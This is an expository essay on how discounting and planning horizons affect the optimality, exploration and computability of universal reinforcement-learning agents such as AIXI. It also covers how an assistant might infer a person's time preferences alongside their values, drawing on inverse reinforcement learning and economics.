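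Finer values also don't guarantee an optimal policy, and can even leave none where real values gave one. Suppose an agent faces a 1/2 chance of disaster at every step until it repairs a machine. If it makes the repair at step k, the chance falls to 1/(k + 1) per step from then on. Disaster is certain eventually whatever the agent does, so with real-valued utilities every policy scores 0 and is therefore optimal. With hyperreal values, a later repair is always better, because the lower risk eventually outweighs the longer wait. But never repairing the machine is worse than repairing it at any step after the first, so no policy is optimal.

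Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge that a discount factor would also separate the two agents in the Garden, but they agree with Legg and Hutter's decision not to use one. At γ = 0.99, the 1% agent has a value of 0.50 and the 99% agent a value of 0.01. The continuous utility, which is 1 − 1/n for a first breach at step n, gives them 0.95 and 0.005. It requires no infinitesimals or ultrafilter, but it makes a breach at step one million almost harmless.

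## What the loss of a fixed horizon costs in learning and computation

When an objective gives significant weight to step one million, rather than almost none, the agent has to learn what its actions will lead to a million steps later and compute which action is best. In an unknown environment, both tasks get harder as the horizon gets longer.

### Heaven and hell

In one of Hutter's environments, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. A second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. A new agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. Whichever action it chooses, it loses all the available reward in one of them, and if it tosses a coin, it loses half in each on average.

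The size of the loss depends on how far ahead the objective counts reward. An agent that enters hell loses less than 100 units of reward under a geometric discount of 0.99, but nearly a million in a plain sum over a lifetime of a million steps. By contrast, in a bandit where one pull reveals which arm is better, the agent loses at most 1 unit on that pull, however long it runs.

Cohen and colleagues credit Hutter with showing that no learner can guarantee bounded regret when environments contain many different traps. A fairer demand is that the agent make the best of whatever situation it has got into. Let V*(t) be the best value that any policy could still achieve from the agent's own history at step t, and V(t) the value of the policy the agent is following. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this demand:

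- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(t) − V(t) shrinks to zero in every environment of a given class.
- It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V*(t) − V(t) over the first n steps shrinks to zero as n grows.

A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps with mistakes shrinks toward zero. If it errs only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, mistakes make up 1% of its first 10,000 steps and 0.1% of its first million.

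Under both definitions, an agent can count as optimal even after falling into a trap. Every policy in hell is worth 0, so whatever the agent does from then on is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this is unavoidable for any learner that can't always undo its mistakes.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring. The same holds for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Going by its title, Orseau's 2013 article on the subject covers agents with computable horizons. Such agents can use geometric or harmonic discounting, but not the universal discount.

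In an extreme case, the prior can stop an agent from exploring. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, take any computable policy and construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but sends it to hell, where the reward is always zero, the first time it deviates. In one version, this environment has 91% of the weight. Deviating is then worth at most 0.09, even if it would lead to maximum reward in every other environment, so AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. While it follows the policy, it sees what it would see without the threat, so the environment's weight stays at 91%.

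With such a prior, AIXI might keep following a rule that predicts a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, although random guessing gets half right. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does learn to predict sequences when its horizon is one step, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". A longer horizon gives an agent more reason to explore in a bandit, but with this prior it also gives AIXI more reason to avoid exploring.

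### How long an exploratory burst has to last

One remedy is to make the agent explore regardless of its beliefs. Lattimore and Hutter built such an agent for deterministic computable environments. It keeps a list of all such environments, adopts the first that fits its history, and follows the best policy for it. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log n steps. On average, it spends fewer than 200 of its first million steps exploring.

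With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal with probability 1. The bursts continue forever and eventually become longer than the agent's fixed horizon. Suppose the agent has adopted a wrong environment and keeps losing value as a result. Each long enough burst then has the same small chance of following the better policy for a whole horizon. Sooner or later one does, and what the agent observes rules out the environment it had adopted.

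With harmonic discounting, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, whether or not a program can compute it. Their proof compares two environments:

1. In the first environment, the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 1/4. Suppose the agent plays down all the way from step t to step 2t. This lowers its average value over the first 2t steps by about 1/16, however large t is. A weakly optimal agent must therefore make such a run for the last time at some point.
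2. The second environment is the same until after that point. From then on, playing down all the way from any step t to step 2t raises the reward for down to 1 forever.
3. The agent never makes another such run, so it sees the same rewards in both environments and never earns more than 1/2 per step.
4. At any later step, switching to down for good would be worth 5/8. Half of the remaining weight falls on steps that pay 1/4, and the other half on steps that pay 1. The agent therefore falls short by at least 1/8 forever.

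The horizon matters because a burst must last about one horizon to rule out a prize the agent would care about. The table shows what fraction of the agent's life up to the end of such a burst is spent on the burst, if it covers half of the remaining weight.

| Weight of step k | Burst at age 1,000 | Share of life | Burst at age 1 million | Share of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 6% | 69 | 0.007% |
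| 1/k³ | about 410 | 29% | about 410,000 | 29% |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 1,000 | 50% | 1 million | 50% |
| 1/k^1.5 | about 3,000 | 75% | about 3 million | 75% |

A geometric agent can tolerate these bursts because they take up a shrinking share of its life. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, that share never falls. Lattimore and Hutter believe that their negative result extends to every computable discount with this kind of horizon, though they expect the proof to be messy. They also expect the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age.

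That leaves a range in between, which they listed as an open problem. With weights of e^(−√k), for example, the horizon at age k is about 1.4√k. It grows without limit, but at age one million it is only about 1,400 steps, or 0.14% of the agent's life. But these weights bring back a time scale. Power discounts avoid one because their horizon is proportional to age, which is also why their bursts take up so much of the agent's life.

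Bounding the total reward doesn't help either. Lattimore and Hutter considered replacing discounting with Legg and Hutter's cap and found that the negative theorems still hold but the positive one doesn't. An environment that meets the cap can require a run of any length before it gives any reward, so no burst is ever long enough. They call this unfortunate because they consider the choice of a discount function a major philosophical problem.

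Each agent is judged by its own discount, so these theorems don't show that a geometric agent would collect more reward than a harmonic one. Suppose an agent must play down 1,000 times in a row to get the prize. At γ = 0.99, doing so is worth 0.25003, while always playing up is worth 0.5, so the geometric agent can ignore the prize and still count as optimal. For a harmonic agent older than 1,000 steps, pursuing the prize is worth more than playing up, so the agent is suboptimal under its own discount if it never discovers the prize.

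### What randomness can and can't repair

No deterministic policy can be strongly optimal under any computable discount, including geometric. Lattimore and Hutter prove this in much the same way, with a run that covers a quarter of the remaining weight. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making such runs, and the environment can then change without the agent noticing. But the proof depends on placing the prize after the last run, and if an agent explores at random, no one can know in advance which run, if any, will be its last.

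In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one before drawing again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value, V*(t) − V(t), shrinks to zero, which is called optimality in mean. The proof covers environments that can be random and in which what happens next may depend on the whole past.

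Leike explains the result by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. In the first, the best policy for the drawn environment is nearly the best for the true one, so the agent does well. In the second, the drawn environment offers more reward than the agent can get in the true one, so the agent's belief in it falls. In the third, the drawn environment offers less, and the agent may act badly for a while. But whenever the agent draws from the first group, its rewards are higher than they would be in the third group's environments, and it learns that those environments are wrong.

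A harmonic agent can be optimal in mean, at least in the two environments of the proof above. Suppose that at each age 2ʲ, starting with j = 2, the agent begins a run of playing down until age 2ʲ⁺¹ with probability 1/j, and otherwise plays up. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, so the agent is certain to make another run eventually and find any prize. The chance that it is in a run at a given age shrinks to zero as it ages, so the expected loss does too. The agent is not strongly optimal, because its value drops every time a run begins. It also explores very slowly. The chance that it has made no run by age one million is about 5%, and by age 10³⁰ still about 1%.

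Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret, meaning that the average loss per step shrinks to zero, but only in recoverable environments. The heaven-and-hell environment is not recoverable, because the agent cannot repair its early mistakes there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal if its horizon stays bounded as it ages. They suspect the result would fail otherwise, because the agent's horizon might grow faster than it could learn about events that far ahead. They also suspect, tenuously in their words, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter's proof doesn't settle this, because it covers only deterministic policies.

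The newest result has a similar limit. AIQI, the agent Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduce in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, doesn't model its environment. For each available action, it predicts the total discounted reward it will receive over the next H steps if it takes that action and then continues as usual. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. For any tolerance ε, there are settings that eventually keep V*(t) − V(t) at or below ε. This result assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct predictor of its own rewards, which depend on how AIQI makes its predictions.

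The settings depend heavily on the horizon. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Kim and Lee's conditions require H to be 917 steps and allow a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average. At γ = 0.9999, H is about 138,000 steps and random actions come at most once in a million steps. "Eventually" can also mean a very long time. If a reward appears only after a particular sequence of ten actions that each look like a mistake, an agent could need random exploration to produce that sequence. At γ = 0.99 and with two possible actions, the chance of this is about 10⁻⁴³.

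Kim and Lee extend the theorem to other discounts if the ratio of each weight to the one before eventually stays below some number less than 1, which keeps the horizon bounded. Under harmonic discounting the ratio approaches 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. AIQI learns by comparing its predictions with the rewards that follow, and a harmonic agent would have to wait too long for them. After making a prediction at age t, it would have to wait another 9,999t steps to see all but 0.01% of the predicted reward.

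### What a program can compute

An agent that could learn everything it needed might still be unable to compute what to do. Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic program can be weakly optimal in all computable environments, whatever the discount. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the program chooses, so the agent always receives 0 when a different action would have given it 1.

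Some uncomputable agents are closer to being computable than others. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) look for versions that are at least limit-computable. A program for a limit-computable problem produces an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. For example, a program can guess that another program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The final guess is always right, but as long as the other program is running, the guess might still change. Leike and Hutter think that any ideal agent should be limit-computable, because an ordinary computer can't approximate anything harder.

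Agents can be placed on a scale of computability. Level 1 agents are computable, and level 2 agents are limit-computable. Level 3 agents are limit-computable only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, and level 4 agents require a stronger oracle. The table gives the levels that have been proved sufficient.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
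|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a discount, recursive value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with a discount, iterative value | 4 | 3 |

Exact optimality is one level harder to compute than ε-optimality because actions can tie. If two actions have different values, close enough estimates will eventually show which is better, but no finite number of estimates can prove that two values are equal. Leike and Hutter regard this as a small problem, since ε can shrink to zero as the agent ages. They also prove that no version of AIXI reaches level 1, whichever programming language defines its prior.

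Level 1 in the first row depends on knowing where to stop. A program that can compute the environment and the discount can ignore everything after the point where less than ε/2 of the current remaining weight is left. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, that point is 459 steps ahead. For a harmonic agent of age k, it is 99k steps ahead, or 99,000 at age 1,000. With weights of 1/(k ln² k), an agent of age 1,000 must look about 10³⁰⁰ steps ahead. All of these searches are finite, but none is practical without shortcuts, since even 459 steps with two possible actions at each step allow about 10¹³⁸ action sequences.

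Capping total reward doesn't limit how far ahead an agent must plan. Suppose the environment shows the agent a computer program and offers two actions. One gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and nothing afterwards. The other makes the environment run the program, one instruction per step, and give a reward of 1 if the program ever halts. The total reward never exceeds 1, and the environment is easy to compute. But to come within 0.2 of the best total for every program it might be shown, the agent would have to know which programs halt. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the agent only needs to simulate 69 instructions, because a reward of 1 any later is worth less than 0.5 now.

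The universal discount has a similar defect. Its sum is finite, but no program can compute how much of its weight lies beyond a given step, so a planner can't compute when to stop. With a continuous utility, it can, provided that the utility is computable and so is the step after which the utility can change by at most ε.

### Which definition of value the agent uses

The last two rows of the table differ only in that recursive value counts the rewards from lives that end early, while iterative value does not. Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and another gives a tiny reward, after which the world continues with no further reward. An agent using iterative value chooses the tiny reward.

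Recursive value is also easier to approximate. Because rewards are never negative, a program's estimate can only rise as it looks further ahead. With iterative value, the program must discard a life that looked good for a million steps if it ends at the next one, so the estimate can also fall. On this scale, recursive value is no harder to compute for a discounted infinite future than for a fixed lifetime.

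For a similar reason, Wyeth and Hutter found the Choquet value easier to approximate than some values based on death. In the earlier example, the missing 20% of the probability goes to a worst continuation with utility 2, and the Choquet value is 6.6. If a program looks further ahead and finds another 10% chance of utility 4, the value rises to 6.8. Further computation can only move probability from the worst case to something at least as good, so each estimate is a lower bound. Now suppose that the missing 20% means death, and that the designer gives a life cut short at this point a utility of 8. The same discovery then lowers the value from 7.8 to 7.4, so the earlier estimate was not a lower bound.

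### Whether these guarantees are worth having

A defender of long horizons can reply that an agent loses little by failing these tests, because the tests are poor. Much of the support for this reply comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, in which Leike and Hutter review theorists' definitions of an optimal agent. Under one of these, a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. They prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for every policy there are environments that reward it and punish other policies.

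An agent's score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure depends on the programming language used to weight environments. If the language gives 99.9% of the weight to a heaven-and-hell environment, every deterministic agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. Fixing the agent's lifetime doesn't remove this dependence, because for any lifetime Leike and Hutter construct a language that makes all policies equally good by scrambling the agent's actions until its life is over.

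Weak asymptotic optimality was the only criterion on their list that was both achievable and demanding, but they had doubts about it too, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap and because it requires a great deal of exploration. For example, BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's doctoral thesis that adds exploration to a Bayesian learner, has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They listed strong optimality as impossible, which has since proved too pessimistic for agents that act at random, such as Inq and AIQI, but an agent can also achieve strong optimality by walking into a trap.

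The reply is right that a guarantee about the infinite future implies little about an agent's first million steps, and Lattimore and Hutter concede that people usually care about more immediate behaviour. But the burden of exploration also arises at finite ages. To rule out a large reward that can be reached only after a run of steps as long as its life so far, a harmonic agent of any age has to spend that long looking for it.

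How much this matters depends on how likely such prizes are. Leike and Hutter exempt ergodic MDPs from their negative results because of Hutter's theorem on growing horizons. A designer who expects an ergodic MDP can therefore let the horizon grow with the agent's age and lose little in learning. But AIXI's prior favours short programs, and a very short program is enough to hide a reward behind a run from step t to step 2t, so the prior gives non-negligible weight to environments with such prizes.

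## Whether time preferences can be learned together with utilities

A designer who doesn't want to decide how much the distant future matters could have the agent learn this from its owner. An agent with a bounded total reward can learn when rewards arrive by observing them, but it can't learn from those observations whether its owner would prefer one good day now or two next month. For that it needs evidence about the owner, most obviously the owner's choices. These depend both on how much the owner values each outcome and on how much a delay reduces that value.

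### Why choices alone don't settle the question

Suppose someone waits ten steps for 3 units of reward instead of taking 1 unit now. If their utility is proportional to the number of units, then 3γ¹⁰ must be at least 1, so γ is at least 0.896. If their utility is the square root of the number of units, then √3 · γ¹⁰ must be at least 1, so γ is at least 0.947. The shortest effective horizon that fits the choice is 6.3 steps with the proportional utility and 12.6 steps with the square-root utility.

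Observing more choices between single dated rewards doesn't help separate utility from discounting. A person with utility xᵃ and discount factor γ values x units at step t at xᵃγᵗ. Raising all such values to the same positive power never changes which of two is larger. For example, taking square roots turns a linear utility with γ = 0.896 into a square-root utility with γ = √0.896 ≈ 0.947, so two people with these preferences make exactly the same choices.

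Lotteries can separate time preferences from utilities. If all the prizes arrive on the same date, the discount affects them equally and drops out. Someone with linear utility is indifferent between a 50% chance of 100 units and 50 units for certain. With square-root utility, the same chance is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the utility of 25 units for certain. An experimenter can estimate the shape of the utility function from lotteries, then use it to infer the discount from choices about delay. Andersen, Harrison, Lau and Rutström did this with Danish adults in 2008 and found much lower discount rates than earlier studies. Assuming linear utility can inflate the estimated rate. Someone who is indifferent between 1 unit now and 3 units in ten steps has a discount rate of 11.6% per step if their utility is linear, but only 5.6% if it is the square root.

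This method assumes that the same utility function governs a person's attitudes to risk and delay. Someone who dislikes gambling for its own sake would seem to have a more curved utility function, and therefore more patience, than they really do.

### Changes that affect only the future

Outside a laboratory, economists must rely on the choices people happen to make. In a standard model, a person chooses repeatedly among a few options. Each option gives immediate utility, plus a random amount that the economist can't observe, and influences the person's situation at the next step. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from a known negative result about this model. For every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of utilities explains the observed choices perfectly. Researchers therefore usually assume a plausible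 value, such as 0.95.

A better approach is to find two situations that offer the same immediate utility but lead to different futures. Economists call the assumption that the immediate utilities are equal an exclusion restriction. Studies of green technology, for example, look at how households respond to rules that change their future expenses but not their present ones.

For example, suppose people in two regions can join a scheme this year that lets them use a service next year, after which the scheme ends. Joining gives the same immediate utility in both regions, and 81% of people join in region A and 50% in region B. Next year, 90% of members use the service in region A and 50% in region B. If the random part of utility has its usual form, the option of using the service is worth −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30 in region A and −ln(1 − 0.5) = 0.69 in region B, a difference of 1.61. The log odds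 of joining differ by 1.45, so a future benefit of 1.61 has the same effect as a present benefit of 1.45. The discount factor is therefore 1.45/1.61, or 0.90.

If the effects last longer, the calculation involves several powers of the discount factor β, and more than one value may fit. A change that brings a benefit of 1 next year and a loss of 1 the year after has a present value of β − β². If people respond as they would to a present benefit of 0.16, β could be either 0.2 or 0.8. Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally narrows β to a finite set rather than a single value. Their result does not cover values near 1, which matter most for an agent with a long horizon. Some problems give a single answer, including those in which a person only decides when to stop.

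An advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them, since there may be no β that fits. An economist with several restrictions can also look for a β that satisfies all of them. But the method requires knowing the distribution of the random part of utility. Abbring and Daljord note that if this distribution could have almost any shape, every discount factor fits the data again.

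### What a wrong discount does to the inferred values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms infer a reward function that would explain a person's observed behavior. Most of them assume a discount factor γ and infer only the rewards, so an error about the person's patience causes an error about their values. Suppose a person passes up a magazine today for a book in ten days. If the algorithm assumes γ = 0.99 per day, it infers that the book is worth at least 1.11 magazines to them. If it assumes 0.9, it infers at least 2.87. An assistant that relied on the second estimate would give up two magazines for a book on the same day, which the person might not want.

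*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, under nearly all standard models of behaviour, an algorithm that assumes the wrong discount factor is no longer guaranteed to find a reward function with the right optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate examine how large the error could be. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is off by any amount, the algorithm can't guarantee that the distance between the learned reward function and the true one is below 0.5.

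Their proof relies on moving reward from one step to another. Suppose a person with γ = 0.99 can go directly to a destination for a reward of 1, or take a two-step detour for no reward. Now add 990 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the second. At γ = 0.99, these changes cancel, so the person behaves as before, and no one observing that behavior can tell the new rewards from the old ones. But at γ = 0.98, the changes make the detour worth 990 − 980 = 10, which is more than the 1 for going directly. An agent that inferred the new rewards but used γ = 0.98 would therefore take the detour.

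This is a worst case. With an error of 0.01, the amount moved has to exceed 100 to reverse a choice worth 1, and with an error of 0.0001 it has to exceed 10,000. An algorithm would be safer if it ruled out such large, nearly cancelling rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest a restriction of this kind on the possible reward functions, provided that the true one is still allowed. However, education and saving for retirement both involve a large sacrifice followed by a slightly larger benefit, so ruling out this pattern altogether would be hard. Other errors do less harm. In the standard model of a person who chooses somewhat at random, the algorithm can be completely wrong about how random the choices are and still infer the right ranking of policies.

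### Learning the discount when the rewards are known

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, approach the problem from the other side. They assume that the rewards are known and infer the discount. Their decision-maker faces the kind of uncertain hazard rate that Fedus and colleagues studied. If its beliefs about this rate follow a gamma distribution, its chance of surviving to time t is

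S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀,

which is a hyperbolic discount with two parameters, α₀ and β₀.

The data are the moments when the decision-maker switches actions and its situation at each switch. The old action has the higher value just before a switch and the new one just after, so the two values must be equal at the switch itself. The algorithm therefore searches for the α₀ and β₀ that make the two values as close as possible across all the observed switches. One neural network approximates the values, and another estimates how they change with the two parameters.

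Schultheis and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, the decision-maker either spent its income or put it into an account that paid interest. In the other, it moved along a line with a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. The researchers added random noise to the switching times and tried 121 pairs of parameters for the first task and 225 for the second. The values at the switches matched best near the true parameters, and the gradients mostly pointed towards them. But the researchers mapped the fit without measuring errors in the estimates, and they used no data from people. The results show that switching times contain information about the discount if the decision-maker acts optimally, the rewards are known and the algorithm has the right formula for the discount.

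In the investment task, the decision-maker spends at first and later invests. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but the decision-maker planned the change from the beginning, because it expected its estimate of the risk to fall as it survived, from 3 per unit of time at the start to 0.3 at time 9. Describing a person who makes a plan and then breaks it would require a different model.

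### Copying or correcting an inconsistent person

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes such a person, who can either go home for a reward of 0 or buy a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that is 30. The person weights a reward t steps from the present by 1/(1 + t). At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they prefer it to going home. But once they have bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

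Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of acting on these preferences. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, changes their mind and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change and never buys the membership. An algorithm that assumed consistent preferences would have to treat the naïve person's behaviour as a mistake or infer that they value buying memberships for its own sake.

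An assistant that copied the naïve person would keep buying memberships and never use them. One that tried to correct the inconsistency would have to decide which preference to follow. It could book a training session, which follows the person's preference when buying the membership, or advise against buying, which follows their later preference to go home.

To correct someone, the assistant would also need to know what the person would do with a different, consistent discount, which it may not be able to infer from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment with a limited number of steps, it can't infer this from observing a person who acts in one of these ways, with some randomness, if the new discount reduces the weight of the next step by a different factor from the person's own. Some other reward function fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads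 to different behaviour under the new discount. For the weights in the gym example, this applies to every geometric discount except γ = 0.5, no matter how long the assistant watches.

The person may not be impatient at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, study people who care about all dates equally but can't forecast the future well. A person imagines a reward t steps away and gets an estimate equal to its true utility plus random noise, whose variance grows in proportion to t. They combine this estimate with what they know about rewards of that kind. If such rewards are worth 0 on average, the best forecast is the noisy estimate multiplied by

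D(t) = 1/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance of the noise per step divided by the variance of the rewards. This is exactly hyperbolic discounting. With α = 0.3, a reward of 3 that is ten steps away has an average forecast of 0.75, so a perfectly patient person would usually take 1 unit now instead.

People with poor foresight also reverse their preferences as a date approaches, because their forecasts improve. They see no reason to commit in advance, whereas a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter might pay to do so. But a naïve one doesn't want to commit either, so we can't always tell poor foresight from impatience by observing whether someone seeks commitment.

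Giving people information is a better test, since it should make a poor forecaster more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite a programme that reduced early retirement by four percentage points by teaching older workers about the benefits of claiming Social Security later. They also mention monkeys that discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled foraging. Rewards that are below average for their kind provide another test. If the average is 1 and D(t) = 0.5, a poor forecaster's average forecast for a reward of 0.5 is 0.75, which is too high, whereas someone who discounts future rewards would undervalue it.

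If a person seems impatient only because of poor foresight, an assistant with better forecasts should ignore the apparent discount. Gabaix and Laibson argue that this discount has no bearing on what is good for the person. If the impatience is a real preference, ignoring it would override what the person wants. Poor foresight and a real preference may both be present, so the assistant would have to estimate how much each contributes.

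A preference for simple explanations, like the one built into AIXI, won't resolve this. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an algorithm that favours the simplest explanation of a single set of data can't learn both a person's rewards and how they act on them. The agent would need other evidence, such as what people say about their choices or how they choose when better informed.

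### Uncertainty about the rate

An agent that can't identify a person's discount can still assign probabilities to its possible values. If it assigns equal probability to γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the expected weight of a reward is the average of its weights under those two values.

| Steps ahead | Weight if γ = 0.9 | Weight if γ = 0.99 | Average weight | Factor for one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
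| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.965 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.305 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.990 |

The factor starts halfway between the two rates and approaches 0.99 as the delay grows, because almost all the remaining weight then comes from that rate. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman made the same point about uncertain interest rates.

The agent can change its plans if it restarts its average at a later step. Suppose it can have 1 unit at step 10 or 1.05 units at step 11. At the start, it gives step 11 a weight 0.965 times that of step 10, so the later reward is worth 1.05 × 0.965 = 1.013 times the earlier one, and it plans to wait. If it restarts the average at step 10, the ratio is 0.945 and the later reward is worth only 0.992 times the earlier one, so it takes the 1 unit. If it keeps its original weights, it waits as planned.

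When γ stands for a chance of survival, updating on survival keeps the agent's plans consistent, as with the uncertain hazard rate. After the agent survives ten steps, the probability that γ is 0.99 has risen from 50% to 72%, which makes the factor for the next step 0.965, as planned. But if γ is a person's preference, the passage of time gives no evidence about it. The agent still thinks the two rates are equally likely, and it stays consistent only if it keeps discounting from the original date.

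*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can learn a survival discount if it gets many attempts at a task. Each attempt ends after a random number of steps, so the weight of step h is the probability that the attempt lasts at least h steps. At step h, the algorithm multiplies future value by the ratio of the next step's weight to the current one, as in the table's last column. If the agent doesn't know the distribution of lengths, it can estimate it from earlier attempts, which an agent with a single life would not have. For geometric weights, estimating the distribution changes the regret bound only by logarithmic factors.

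### How much each rate should count

A constant reward of 1 per step has a total value of 10 if γ = 0.9 and 100 if γ = 0.99. Averaging these totals gives the higher γ far more influence, even if the agent considers both equally likely. Suppose the agent can give up some reward now to receive 1 unit at every later step. The later rewards are worth 9 units at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so on average they are worth giving up to 54 units now.

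The designer could instead scale the weights so that they add up to 1 under each rate. A unit now is then worth 0.1 or 0.01, averaging 0.055, and the stream is worth 0.9 or 0.99, averaging 0.945. The agent should give up at most 0.945/0.055, or about 17 units, for the stream. This limit is less than a third of the earlier one, even though the beliefs and possible preferences are the same.

We can't tell from the person's choices which scale is right, because we infer from them how the person ranks outcomes, and multiplying all the person's utilities by ten leaves that ranking unchanged. The first method gives a unit of immediate reward the same weight under both rates. A designer could just as well give a unit of reward at step 100 the same weight under both, which would multiply the influence of the impatient rate by about 13,800. The agent would then begin by acting almost exactly as if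 γ were 0.9. A designer who chooses the date at which the rates count equally is therefore still choosing a time parameter.

Making the weights add up to 1 requires no such date, and it leads to a familiar result. Suppose the agent considers every γ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a unit now counts equally under each rate, the average weight of a reward t steps away is 1/(t + 1), and these weights have an infinite sum. If the weights add up to 1 under each rate, the average weight of step k is

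∫ (1 − γ) γᵏ⁻¹ dγ = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1)).

We can interpret Hutter's harmonic discount as complete uncertainty about a geometric discount rate γ, with every rate given the same total weight. But the assumption that all values of γ are equally likely depends on the length of a step. If the agent acts twice as often, each γ becomes √γ, and the new values are no longer equally likely.

### Whether an impatient learner will pay to learn patience

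Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes a general agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. The agent assigns probabilities to a pool of possible utility functions over histories, based on what it has observed, and maximises expected utility averaged over the pool. Since each function can combine particular values with a particular discount, the agent can learn both together. Dewey gives his agent a fixed lifetime, but Wyeth and Hutter's continuous utilities suggest a way to remove this limit. If every utility function in the pool is continuous and they all share the same upper and lower bounds, policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same average value. With finitely many actions and percepts, an optimal policy then exists, provided that the agent treats evidence about the right utility function like any other evidence.

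Without shared bounds, differences in scale can make the expected total reward infinite. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to γ = 0.5, 1/4 to γ = 0.75, 1/8 to γ = 0.875 and so on. A constant reward of 1 then totals 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each value of γ adds 1 to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. Scaling every total to 1 keeps the expected total finite.

An agent that is uncertain about its owner's discount factor γ has a reason to give something up to learn it, unlike an agent with γ fixed at 0.9, whose objective wouldn't change with the answer. Suppose the uncertain agent can give up 30 units now for 1 unit at every later step. This trade loses 21 units if γ = 0.9 and gains 69 if γ = 0.99. The table shows how much the agent would give up for a reliable answer from its owner before deciding.

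| Probability that γ = 0.99 | If a unit now counts equally under both rates | If total weights are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 units | 6.3 units |
| 1% | 0.69 units | 0.07 units |

An agent that is 99% sure its owner is impatient will still give up something to find out, but the amount can differ by a factor of ten depending on the scale. If asking meant giving up half a unit, whether the agent ever found out would depend on the scale.

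Distant decisions pose the opposite problem. Relative to their weight under γ = 0.9, the weight of future rewards under γ = 0.99 grows by a factor of 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, per step. If a unit at the start counts equally under both rates, an agent that is 99% sure of 0.9 gives the patient rate, 0.99, more influence from step 49 on. An owner who discounts at 0.9 still does so at step 100, but by then the agent is investing for a future that this owner hardly cares about. To prevent this, the agent would need evidence that raises the odds against the patient rate by at least 10% per step on average. Restarting the average over rates at every step would also keep the agent closer to its owner's present wishes, but it would then break its plans, as in the choice between 1 and 1.05 units. The conflict disappears once the agent knows the rate, because a single geometric discount gives consistent plans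 no matter when the counting starts.
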